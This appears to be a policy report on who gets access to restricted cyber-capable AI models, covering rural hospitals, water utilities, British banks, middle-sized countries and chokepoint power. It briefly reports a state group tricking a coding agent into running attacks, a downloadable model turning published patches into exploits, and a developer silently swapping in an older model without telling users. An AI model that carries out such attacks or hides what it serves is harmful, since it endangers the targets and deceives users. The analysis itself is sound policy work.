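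Microsoft's partners estimated that fixing the main risks would cost $30,000 to $40,000 at an independent hospital with about 50 beds and 200 computer users, and $70 million to $75 million across all US rural hospitals. Microsoft sells some of the products involved, so it has an interest in hospitals doing this work. The estimate covers one round of repairs but not the salary of someone to keep the systems secure afterwards. The national total is less than a tenth of the $1 billion that OpenAI has promised to frontline defenders.

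Microsoft also offered rural hospitals free security updates until 14 October 2026 for up to 250 computers running Windows 10, an old version of its operating system. The American Hospital Association's *AHA, Microsoft Extend Rural Health Resiliency Offerings* (2025) had announced this as a one-year extension. The deadline was badly timed, since the number of published flaws in Microsoft's products had surged after Glasswing began. A hospital that did not replace its Windows 10 computers or arrange further updates by the deadline no longer gets security updates for them.

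Google's programme is harder to assess because there are no public figures on how many hospitals it has reached or what its pilot achieved. In 2024 Google promised free advice on protecting computers and other devices, money to help hospitals move to newer software, and a pilot with four or five rural hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google steps up cybersecurity efforts in healthcare*. The National Rural Health Association still listed the programme as a resource in July 2026.

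### Water utilities after the summer attacks

In the summer of 2026, attackers hit water utilities in several US states. Officials suspected Iranian involvement but had not confirmed it by 10 August. OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access to its Daybreak cyber models and technical help. Michigan received such an offer, according to SamSearch's *OpenAI Provides $1M Cybersecurity Support to Michigan's Water Infrastructure* (2026), a summary of a state notice. It isn't clear whether the $1 million was for each state or for all of them.

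OpenAI says teams used the support to review code and system settings, confirm findings, write patches and check that the fixes worked, all while the water kept running. This is evidence that the support was used as well as offered, and reviewing settings could help a utility that has no code of its own. But OpenAI did not say how many utilities took part, how large they were, or how many problems they fixed.

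It also held meetings for utilities. The second, around the start of September, drew participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia whose organisations together serve more than half the US population. The group must have included many large utilities to cover that many people. A town system with 3,000 customers adds almost nothing to the total, so the share of the population covered can be high even if most small systems were absent.

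The White House is running its own test in Texas, Project Watershed 250, which began at the end of August and will stress-test water utilities for six months (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House launches water cybersecurity pilot in Texas*). The results should help the government decide whether to expand the project to other states (Sabin, 2026, *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*). Small and rural utilities lack the money and in-house staff for such work, so the test will be most informative if it records how much outside labour each utility needed.

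### Local governments and the MS-ISAC pilot

On 3 September OpenAI and the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot for state, local and tribal governments and operators of critical infrastructure. The Center is the nonprofit parent of MS-ISAC. Participants use OpenAI's technology to find problems, check whether they are real, decide which to fix first and fix them. They get training and direct help with this work. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the pilot would last six months and include a group of water utilities.

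The Center plans to include organisations of different sizes, regions and levels of security experience. This is sensible, because advice based only on large, well-run cities might be useless to a county with one IT employee. The pilot could eventually matter to some rural hospitals, since MS-ISAC's thousands of members include public hospitals. After the pilot, the Center intends to publish guidance and lessons for others.

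It has not published the number of participants or any results, which is reasonable for a pilot only three months old. So far, the pilot shows that OpenAI and the Center want to reach small governments, but not that they have made any of them safer. The most useful result would be the number of staff hours each completed repair took, because small governments have more to repair than their staff have time for.

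Anthropic had started a similar programme in June, offering up to $15 million in credits to state, local and tribal governments. Smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 each, and those responsible for power, water or transit might get more, according to SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments*. Participants also got ready-made workflows and weekly training. Anthropic capped the group at 100 members.

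Reports differed on which model they would get. GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) presented the credits as a chance to try Mythos, the restricted model. But SC Media listed Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Security and Claude Code, and StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reported that Anthropic had described the programme as distinct from Glasswing. Members with Claude Security may have benefited indirectly from Mythos once it began running that product's scans in August, though this would have helped states that write some of their own software more than small towns.

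OpenAI says it later waived its licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and halved its usage prices for all state, local and tribal governments. A town can therefore get a good general model very cheaply.

The companies made these offers while the federal government was withdrawing support. StateScoop reported that state and local governments were struggling to make up for cancelled federal cybersecurity funding, and federal support for MS-ISAC had also changed. Credits are a poor substitute for that funding, since a town cannot use them to hire an employee or buy a firewall.

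### Why access alone may not help

If the 25-bed hospital with one IT employee did get a restricted model and used it to find a weakness, its options would depend on who controls the affected system.

| Where the weakness is | Who can remove it | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records system | The vendor | Report the flaw, then agree a time to install the patch |
| Infusion pump or scanner | The manufacturer | Take the device out of use to update it, or move it to a separate part of the network |
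| Old system without support | Usually nobody | Isolate the system or pay to replace it |
| Accounts, firewall and remote logins | The hospital | Change the settings |

Large hospital groups have the same problem. Edathumparampil told Becker's that hospitals update records systems slowly because doctors and nurses need them running at all times. Glynn Stanton, security chief at Yale New Haven Health, said healthcare relies on some old platforms that will never get a patch. Jason Elrod, security chief at MultiCare Health System, said, "I cannot make all my vulnerable systems invulnerable." In Digital Health Insights' *What could Claude Mythos mean for healthcare cyber risks?* (2026), Elrod recommends limiting how far an intruder can get, for example by dividing a network into sections so that a break-in at the billing office does not reach the infusion pumps.

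A hospital has the most control over its own accounts and settings, and it has the least need for a restricted model to secure them. Turning on a second login check does not require finding new flaws, and a public model can explain how to do it. Lacking that check can do serious damage. In 2024 attackers got into Change Healthcare, a supplier to much of the US health sector, through a system that did not have one. A model that reads source code also does little to stop an employee from typing a password into a fake login page. In Microsoft's analysis of 13 hospital systems, 93 percent of malicious activity involved phishing campaigns or ransomware, and most of it came by email.

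The hospital's IT employee also has to check the model's findings before repairing anything. If there are 200 findings and each takes half an hour to assess, checking them takes 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. During that time, nobody is available for other work, such as resetting passwords or fixing the emergency room printer. Even in healthcare organisations that have a security chief, the chief's biggest problem is a lack of resources to protect the network, according to Weiss of Health-ISAC.

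Water utilities may not know what equipment they have, according to a Scientific American interview. A model can't assess a control device that nobody has listed. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* reports that many operators need more people who understand how to protect physical systems. A change that is harmless on an office computer might stop a pump, so a person who knows the plant has to judge the risk.

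Better models will reduce the checking that staff have to do. A current model can already remove duplicate findings, identify machines that outsiders can reach and draft a request to the vendor, so the 200 findings might shrink to ten that need a person's attention. This is a good reason to offer small institutions access even if they have few staff. But the employee still needs enough time and knowledge to review those ten, and the vendor has no obligation to act quickly on what a small customer's AI finds.

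### Shared services

A shared service puts the model and the experts in one organisation that works for many members. Small hospitals have asked for something like this. Microsoft met the IT leaders of Sky Lakes in 2024 to learn from the attack. The leaders said rural hospitals could not monitor such complicated systems themselves and would benefit greatly from ready-made managed services. They also wanted standard instructions for responding to an attack, since each hospital was writing its own.

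The water sector has begun to build such a service, the Water Watch Center, which opened in August with the National Rural Water Association as its hub. Five security firms (Rapid7, Defendify, Legato Security, L1 Secure and Sentinel Technologies) provide managed detection and response, meaning they watch a customer's network and raise the alarm when something looks wrong. They also share threat information and patches with one another and report their findings to the association.

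When the software on a utility's network detects a possible attack or a vulnerability, the firm sends the utility an alert and a report. The utility can then fix the problem itself or ask for a volunteer expert, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The volunteers come from DEF CON Franklin, a project that the DEF CON hacker conference, the University of Chicago and the rural water association started in late 2024. They had already been helping utilities map their networks and set up basic protections. Cybersecurity Dive reported that this work improved the security and confidence of the utilities taking part, though this early group was too small to show whether the approach would work nationally.

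More than 100 water systems in 26 states had contacted the center by late November (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). Contacting the center is a first step, so fewer may have monitoring in place. Even if all of them were small systems, meaning those serving fewer than 10,000 people, they would be only about one in 450 systems of that size. Franklin had recruited nearly 450 volunteers by August, or about one for every 100 small systems. That is plenty for the utilities that have contacted the center but far too few for the whole sector.

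The center can help without a frontier model, but its five firms could add one to their monitoring. Sharing experts also saves time. An expert who has seen the same badly configured remote login at 30 utilities can recognise the next one in minutes, while each utility's own employee would have to work it out from the beginning. Hospitals could save time the same way, because many of them buy the same few records systems. A shared team could check one common set-up thoroughly and send every hospital the same short list of changes. It would also have more influence over a slow vendor than a single 25-bed hospital does.

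Health-ISAC already passes threat warnings among hospitals. Its *Rural Hospitals Turn to Threat Intelligence Networks to Strengthen Cybersecurity Defenses* argues that rural hospitals should rely on such networks because their own budgets go to patient care. But a hospital that receives a warning still has to act on it. A hospital without security staff would be better served by outside experts who can log in and make agreed changes themselves.

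As with other managed providers, one break-in at a shared service could expose many clients. Limiting each expert's access to what a job requires would reduce this risk, as would requiring the hospital's approval for every change. Somebody also has to be on site to unplug a device or restart a pump. So a shared service reduces the number of skilled people the sector needs, but each hospital or utility still needs someone who answers the phone and has the authority to act.

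Public money may be available for this, at least for hospitals. The federal Rural Health Transformation Program is sending $50 billion to the states, and MedCity News' *Rural US Healthcare Has A Cybersecurity Problem* argues that it can help pay for the trained people, tested backups and emergency procedures that rural hospitals lack. Microsoft's estimate of the cost of fixing the main risks at every rural hospital in the country is about 0.15 percent of that sum.

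## Access outside the United States

Rural hospitals and small water utilities in the United States mostly lacked the money, staff or source code to make much use of a restricted model. The large British banks had all three, but in July 2026, three months after JPMorganChase got Claude Mythos Preview, they still did not know when they would get it. Foreign organisations also needed the US government's agreement. Companies controlled from China or Russia could not get access because Anthropic does not serve them.

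### Which foreign organisations had access

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had used Mythos Preview by May. Its staff measured how far the model could get through simulated attacks. These tests help British officials judge what an attacker might do, but they don't find flaws in British companies' systems. The institute also had no guarantee of early access to later models. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote in September that Anthropic had reportedly left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time.

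The organisations that Anthropic added in June came from more than 15 countries. Anthropic said most of them provided critical infrastructure to many more countries, so some of the benefit would cross borders through shared software. But most of the organisations could still have been from the United States. For example, 135 US organisations and one from each of 15 other countries would fit the description. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its announcement, so it does not confirm reports that Samsung, NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access.

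OpenAI was quicker to offer its cyber model to foreign banks. Around the start of June, it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to financial organisations in the UK, the EU, Japan and Canada, according to DIGIT. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, accepted the offer after talks in Tokyo with OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Cyber Daily reported. She did not name the institutions that would use it, and expected Japan to get Mythos as well.

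| Who | Model or programme | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview | Confirmed, for testing |
| Glasswing members in more than 15 countries | Mythos Preview | Anthropic confirmed the number of countries but gave no names |
| Samsung, NATO and ENISA | Mythos | Reported only |
| A few banks in Britain, mainly arms of US lenders | Mythos | A UK government adviser said so, without naming them |
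| Nine large UK banks | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Press reports of an offer |
| Japanese financial institutions | GPT-5.5-Cyber | The finance minister accepted an offer |

### The British banks' wait

In April, Barclays, Lloyds and NatWest were among the banks asking for Mythos, O'Donoghue (2026) reported in *UK banks seek access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. On 16 April, Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said UK financial institutions would have the model "in the next week", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

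Six weeks later, British banks were still waiting for access to Mythos. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said on 29 May that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis, but that this had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration", according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*. His explanation would fit the White House's objection in late April to giving about 70 more organisations access, though it is unclear whether any British bank was among them.

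OpenAI's offer came within days. FStech's *UK banks gain access to OpenAI cybersecurity tool* reported that OpenAI had "granted" nine major UK banks access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, and named Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide. DIGIT wrote that OpenAI had "offered" access, a weaker claim because a bank normally has to vet a new supplier before using its model on live systems. NatWest and Santander already had access under existing agreements.

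Anthropic argued that Mythos was more capable than GPT-5.5-Cyber and needed more safeguards. But the AI Security Institute found that the two models reached "a similar level of performance" in cyber tests. If the institute was right, a British bank that took up the offer immediately was about two months behind JPMorganChase.

The order of 12 June made matters worse by barring foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reported that Downing Street lobbied the White House for an exemption. A day later, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reported that White House officials saw "zero chance" of one. The controls ended for every country two weeks after that, and Britain does not seem to have received special treatment.

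Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank and an AI adviser to the finance ministry, said in an interview that a few banks in Britain had Mythos by mid-July, but that they were mainly the UK operations of US lenders (Seers, *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*). A US bank's London office might therefore be able to test its systems with Mythos while a British competitor could not. The chief executive of one of Britain's largest banks said that the big British lenders still had no timeline for access.

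It is unclear when British banks caught up, or whether all of them have. Anthropic told Reuters in July that it had begun rolling out Mythos 5 abroad, but did not say where. In October it opened the newer Mythos 5.1 to applicants through its Cyber Verification Program, which presumably gave the banks another route. The US government also reviews each application for the widest level of access.

The delay probably mattered less to the banks' security than the headlines suggested. In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, dated 9 July, Bailey (2026) told the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee that Mythos was no longer the only model of its kind, and that many firms were already using the latest models they could get.

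Bailey was at least as worried about the patching that has to follow once a model finds the flaws. If banks and their suppliers have to patch much faster and more often, they will make more mistakes, and a bad patch can take a payment system offline even without an attack. Access to Mythos would not have solved that problem and might have made it worse.

### Nagel's competition argument

Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, made the best-known case for wider access in a keynote speech in Rome on 21 April. The speech, *Already here, not yet everywhere* (Nagel, 2026), was mostly about how AI would affect growth, inflation and financial stability. Nagel called Mythos a "double-edged sword" and wanted to prevent its misuse, but *Mythos access must be granted on level playing field, Nagel says* (The Star, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "all relevant institutions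 should have access to such technology to avoid competitive distortions".

Suppose a German bank and a US bank compete to handle payments for the same manufacturer. The US bank can use the model to find weaknesses in its systems before criminals do, so it may have fewer break-ins and outages. It can also tell the manufacturer that it tests its systems with the best tool available. The German bank may be just as well run, but it has to spend more on testing and may still miss flaws. Better management would not remove this disadvantage, because it results from a San Francisco company's decision about who gets access.

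A supervisor worried only about financial stability might be content if the largest banks had the model, since their failure would do the most damage, but one worried about competition would also want access for their smaller rivals. Nagel's word "relevant" doesn't specify which smaller banks should be included. Nagel also wanted to prevent misuse, which becomes harder with every extra user.

Michael Theurer, Nagel's colleague at the Bundesbank, said German banks knew about the threat but could not test which flaws Mythos would find in their systems without access to it. He wanted Europe to officially request access, according to The Star's *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026), and sources told Reuters that Anthropic planned to give European banks access soon. Theurer also warned in it-daily's *Banks worried* that companies without the technology might come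 to depend on state help.

Claudia Buch, who chairs the European Central Bank's supervisory board, took a different line from Nagel in an interview with *Les Echos* on 2 June (Buch, 2026), though she was not replying to him. Asked whether European companies were at a disadvantage over Mythos, she said the ECB was in contact with its international counterparts, but that what mattered was for banks to use the technology they already had. This was better advice for a bank's security team in June, because they could act on it immediately. Frank Elderson, also of the ECB, gave similarly usable advice in a Startmag article, saying that banks should immediately repair the minor flaws they used to leave for later, since a model can combine them.

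Neither answer rebuts the competition argument, because a bank that uses ordinary tools well is still behind a rival that does the same and also has Mythos. Bailey came closer to an objection in July, when he wrote to the Treasury Committee that some restriction was an important part of managing the risks. Nagel could accept that and still question why access should depend on nationality.

The argument was strongest in the first weeks after the launch, when Anthropic had publicly named one bank and OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.5, which brought a similar jump in cyber ability. It weakened somewhat once OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to banks in the EU. It is hard to tell whether early access shifted any business, because banks seldom disclose break-ins or explain why a client left. But the same question will come up with each new model that a developer gives to US banks first.

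### What a middle-sized country can do

*Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper published in August by two University of Surrey researchers, asks how countries without a leading AI developer can protect themselves. Defenders in these countries may not be able to afford the best models, may lack the computers to run them, or may lose access because another state restricts exports. But attackers can download open-weight models or misuse ordinary commercial accounts. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used such accounts to trick Anthropic's coding agent into doing most of the work in attacks on about thirty organisations.

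Almost no other country can solve the access problem by training a national model as good as the best American ones. The cost of hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, whereas Isambard-AI, Britain's best-known public AI supercomputer, draws about five megawatts. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for the most advanced AI.

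A country can afford several more modest kinds of control. The paper gives rough costs for them.

| What the country controls | What this involves | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running models | Domestic computers that serve open-weight or licensed models to government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Data and rules | Legal power over the data that systems use, and to audit those systems | Modest, mostly legal work |
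| National models | Adapting open-weight models to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model |
| Testing and skills | Independent tests, and people who can operate the systems | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

The option in the first row is the most useful if a foreign government cuts off access, because nobody abroad can switch off a model that runs on domestic machines. But in July, British and US government testers found that Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model, did worse on hacking tasks than the leading US models. On a simulated company network with 32 steps from first entry to full control, it completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, and finished once in ten attempts. It failed to run its own code using any of 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while the best closed models succeeded with about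 20.

That is a large gap for finding and exploiting flaws, though open models improve quickly. It matters less for sorting alerts, reviewing code or deciding which patches to install first, tasks that make up much of a defender's day. Defenders can download the model, but its maker recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. The paper also advises keeping a copy of the model's files, because the US government has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open-weight models.

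The paper recommends that banks and operators of essential services use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, keep an open-weight model as a fallback, and practise switching to it. It also recommends that governments negotiate for published criteria, advance notice and exemptions for allies. Rees similarly suggested that Britain build relationships with AI companies in France and China.

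The paper concludes that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic, because it already has strong researchers and security agencies. That is probably right, but the events of June suggest that diplomacy is unreliable. The White House reportedly gave Britain, one of its closest allies, no hope of an exemption, and OpenAI's offer helped the British banks more than the lobbying did. But both suppliers were American, so a broader US order could have cut off both at once.

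The June order lasted only 18 days, so it could be dismissed as an aberration. The paper replies that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works, though a single case can't settle this. But the large British banks' difficulty began before the order and continued after it, so a country should also plan for never being given a model.

The paper's advice to spend on basic security may be its best. Attackers who use AI still mostly get in through unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. A country with little money would almost certainly get more protection today by spending it on fixing these problems than on training a model.

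### Countries with less bargaining power

*Sovereign by necessity?* recounts that Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after ransomware attacks on its government. A small country can need good defences as badly as a large one, but it has much less to offer in return for them. OpenAI reportedly offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to banks in June, all in rich and important markets. Few countries could make a deal like that of the United Arab Emirates, which has spent heavily on AI and secured a partnership with the United States by accepting US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

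Hosting data centres would not by itself secure a country's access to advanced models. Kenya is using its geothermal energy to attract a data-centre campus with foreign partners, which may bring jobs and cheaper computing, but the country still depends on foreign platforms and hardware. In June, customers who used Anthropic's newest models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. Users of a US company's model running in Kenya could presumably lose access in the same way.

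A more promising option is sharing the cost. Several small states could jointly pay for one regional computing centre and one team of testers, which the paper considers a workable middle path. These states also benefit from the patches that Glasswing's members write for widely used software, provided someone installs them.

### Barred by ownership

A British bank without access to Mythos in May could ask again, improve its security, get its government to lobby, or buy one of Anthropic's public models while it waited. A company controlled from China has none of these options with Anthropic, which refuses to sell it even the public models. The rule depends on who controls the company, so opening an office in London or Singapore does not help.

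Anthropic's reasons for excluding British banks and Chinese-controlled firms also differ. It left out the banks because it had few places and the US government had objections, and it said it wanted to admit more organisations abroad. It bars Chinese-controlled firms to keep its models away from them. The US order in June covered every foreigner, whether from an ally or an adversary.

The ownership rule also harms people outside China. Mosk's comparison group included Chinese makers of cheap home routers, which people in many countries use. If such a company cannot use Claude to find the flaws in its routers, a clinic in Nairobi that owns one stays exposed for longer. The company can turn to Chinese models such as Kimi K3, and outside researchers can still report flaws to it. Someone with access to Mythos could also help the clinic by scanning the open-source software inside the router, but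 the manufacturer would have to build the repair into an update.

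## Whether choosing recipients gives the chooser lasting power

The British banks' long wait for Claude Mythos Preview raises the question of whether choosing recipients gives companies and officials power over other institutions that lasts longer than any one model.

### The chokepoint effect

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines how states gain this kind of hold through the networks that carry money and information around the world. These networks tend to grow unevenly, because new members prefer to join where most others already are, and eventually a few hubs handle most of the traffic. The paper calls a state's ability to cut others off from such a hub, or penalise them for using it, the chokepoint effect. To have this ability, the state needs legal or physical control of the hub, as well as laws and agencies that let it use that control.

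One of their main examples is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions. It linked about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A bank that loses access to SWIFT can't easily switch to a competitor, because a messaging system is of little use until other banks join.

Farrell and Newman also describe a "panopticon effect", in which whoever controls a hub can watch what passes through it. AI developers have some of this power too. OpenAI may limit its permissive models for customers whose requests it cannot see. A developer that sees which flaws its customers are looking for can learn a lot about those customers' weaknesses.

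Farrell and Newman wrote about states, but *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) uses a definition that covers any actor, possibly including an AI company, that can turn its place in a network into a bargaining advantage.

Restricted AI models only partly fit the concept. Farrell and Newman exclude goods that many suppliers sell without a shared network, and they treat dependence on a single supplier as a different kind of power. Mythos scans a bank's code equally well however many other banks use it, so its users could leave more easily than SWIFT's members could. In April, Mythos was more like a product in short supply than a hub.

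A scarce product can still give its supplier power. Whoever grants early access can demand something in return if defenders need the capability, they have no substitute for it, a single party can refuse them access, and they cannot appeal.

### Whether defenders need a restricted model

The need for early access depends on the work. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber tests, mostly of writing exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a margin of error from 3 to 13 months. At the earlier pace, the best models would have reached its level around November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

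Epoch AI also explains why some earlier comparisons had found the two models about equal. Some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Glasswing partners received. Other tests were too easy to separate the two models. A British bank that got GPT-5.5-Cyber instead of Mythos may therefore have been further behind in exploit writing than those comparisons suggested.

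Epoch AI could not tell how much of the gain in finding flaws came from the model and how much from companies' extra spending on the search. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. In curl, whose maintainers had already run several AI scanners, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes a researcher with early access who said AI had for some time been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with".

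A company that makes software or tests other companies' defences had a use for Mythos, especially to prove which flaws were dangerous. A rural hospital that can't keep up with the patches it already has did not need the model itself, and a developer has little power over an organisation that doesn't need its product.

### Who can refuse, and who can overrule a refusal

Anthropic could refuse access to Mythos, but it couldn't stop others from offering something similar, as OpenAI did for British banks within about two months. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre. In its latest tests, however, the testers had switched off the safeguards that ordinary users face, and each developer still decides who gets its model's full ability.

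The US government is in a stronger position because the companies with the best closed models are American. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, describes the restrictions on Anthropic's newest models and OpenAI's government-supervised release of GPT-5.6 as part of the same trend. Competition between developers doesn't help customers much if one government can restrain all the developers.

The government has also obtained a concession from a developer in return for access. Anthropic got its models back after promising, among other things, to work with officials on how it releases future ones. This is the clearest public case of anyone trading access for a concession. No comparable case is publicly known in which Anthropic or OpenAI extracted a concession from a bank or hospital, though organisations that lobbied for months for a place had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the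 developers.

The chooser's power also depends on how much it loses by refusing access. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, lists three features of a true chokepoint: one country or group of close allies has a near monopoly, substitutes are unavailable in the short term, and cutting off the target does little harm to the controlling side. The June order fits the third feature poorly, since American customers lost both models too. By contrast, Anthropic loses almost nothing by refusing a single applicant such as a small hospital, so it has little commercial reason to reconsider.

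Applicants still have few ways to appeal. In April, an organisation that Anthropic passed over had no detailed rule to cite and nobody else to ask. Since October, Anthropic has let rejected applicants to its verification tiers reapply, but Anthropic still makes the decision each time.

### The case that power is concentrating

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the Trump administration governs by controlling access to important goods, money and information, so that it can reward allies and punish enemies. Executive Order 14409 would suit this method because officials and a developer could restrict a model to their "trusted partners" indefinitely.

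The order is voluntary, and the essay suggests that large developers would join because they have staked billions of dollars on AI and want the government to help protect their lead. By taking part, they gain some of the state's legitimacy and help write rules that smaller competitors will face. AI developers are the only outside group the order names as helping to design the framework. Within a day of the order's release, the law firm A&O Shearman was urging companies to approach agencies early and position themselves to become trusted partners. A large company can easily follow that advice, but a town water utility probably can't.

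The essay concedes that the order may have no effect. Events so far partly support its argument. The government helped choose recipients and kept the framework secret, but it lifted its export controls within three weeks, and ordinary users had GPT-5.6 by August. Lasting restrictions have applied mainly to the versions with the fewest safeguards.

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepts that holding back Mythos for a time may have been right, but warns that companies with worse motives could later use the same approach to control who may use AI and what answers users get.

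An incident in June shows how a developer might do this. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it used an older model to answer requests that looked like attempts to copy the new model's abilities, and didn't tell users. Researchers objected, and two days after the launch Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. A hidden refusal is worse than an open one because the user doesn't know to look elsewhere.

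A developer that gives governments early access is helping to protect them, so it may have to decide which ones deserve protection. It might face two factions that both claim to be a country's lawful government, or an elected ally that starts jailing its opponents. A rule such as "credible defenders first" would not settle either case, because someone at the company would still have to decide who is credible. A group planning to seize power would also have a reason to pressure or infiltrate the company.

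No such case has become public. But Anthropic already makes one political judgement by barring companies controlled from China or Russia, and its staff have no democratic mandate to make harder ones.

### What restriction protects

If developers released every model's files to everyone, nobody would have the power to choose recipients, but attackers would get the models too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that a developer cannot withdraw a model people have downloaded, and that users can remove its safeguards. Defenders can have a head start only if someone keeps the model from attackers for a while, and that requires choosing who gets it first.

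Patches also spread part of the benefit to people without access, which makes being left out less harmful. But the developer still has the power to leave people out, and a published fix can expose even people who update promptly until the update reaches them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October finding that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned Firefox security fixes into working one-click exploits after Mozilla had published the fixes but before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

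### How long a lead lasts

The premise that defenders have no substitute holds only until someone can supply one, and in this respect AI models are closer to medical masks than to rare earths. In January 2020 the United States was importing roughly three quarters of its medical masks from China, and American shops ran out when China curbed exports. But American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year, so Fishman doesn't count masks as a chokepoint. A new rare-earth mine, by contrast, typically takes nine years to start producing.

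In June Anthropic estimated that its rivals would take 6 to 12 months to match Mythos. Open-weight models are the most important substitutes, because no developer or government can take them back. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Estimates for general ability are similar. The Stimson Center used the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate of 6 to 9 months. *Kimi K3*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, shortened this to perhaps 3 to 5 months after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced the model of that name in July. Epoch AI puts the average since January at four months.

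Kimi K3 was still weak at writing exploits, scoring 32.2 percent against an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its files in November.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. On one network, Kimi completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Neither model completed the hardest network. Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better, but the two are clearly close on this kind of task. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos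 at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi refused nothing and that each successful attack cost about $42.

About seven months after Project Glasswing began, anyone with enough computing power could download and run Kimi, a model with roughly the attack skills of Mythos. This was slightly sooner than Anthropic had forecast, though Anthropic had predicted many such models, and Kimi was the first with open weights.

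Open-weight models can't replace a head start, because they reach defenders and attackers on the same day. They do limit how far behind an organisation can fall, and no foreign government can switch them off. Only another developer's model can replace a head start, and only if it arrives before the open models catch up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in the spring, and it probably did more than the open-weight model Kimi to limit Anthropic's power over excluded defenders.

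### Short leads in succession

An organisation that always gets the newest model first can stay ahead indefinitely, even if each lead lasts only four to seven months, because developers now release new models before such a lead runs out. When AISI published its Kimi results, Anthropic's vetted users already had Mythos 5.2.

The lead may even be growing when measured by ability. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months, whereas they used to take eight. If capability doubles every d months and the followers are L months behind, then:

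leader's capability ÷ followers' capability = 2^(L/d)

Followers can fall further behind in capability even as the lag in months shrinks. The midpoint of AISI's estimate for 2025 is a lag of eight months. With a doubling time of eight months, the leader would have been twice as capable as its followers. The midpoint for July 2026 is five and a half months, but with a doubling time of four months, the leader is about 2.6 times as capable. This calculation is rough, since "twice as capable" depends on the test.

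The extra ability may matter less to defenders over time. Some of the flaws Mythos found in its first months had been in code for many years, and a software maker needs to remove an old flaw only once. A company that scans five months late can still remove it, provided nobody has exploited it first. Later models will find subtler flaws, and programmers will keep adding new ones, so later head starts will still be useful, though probably less so than the first.

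No developer is sure to stay ahead. A company that Anthropic turns away may find that OpenAI or Google has the better model next time. Repeated short leads therefore give lasting power to the small group of leading developers more than to any one of them. The US government's power is more durable, because it has jurisdiction over the whole group. But that power depends on the best models still being American and on other countries still relying on them.

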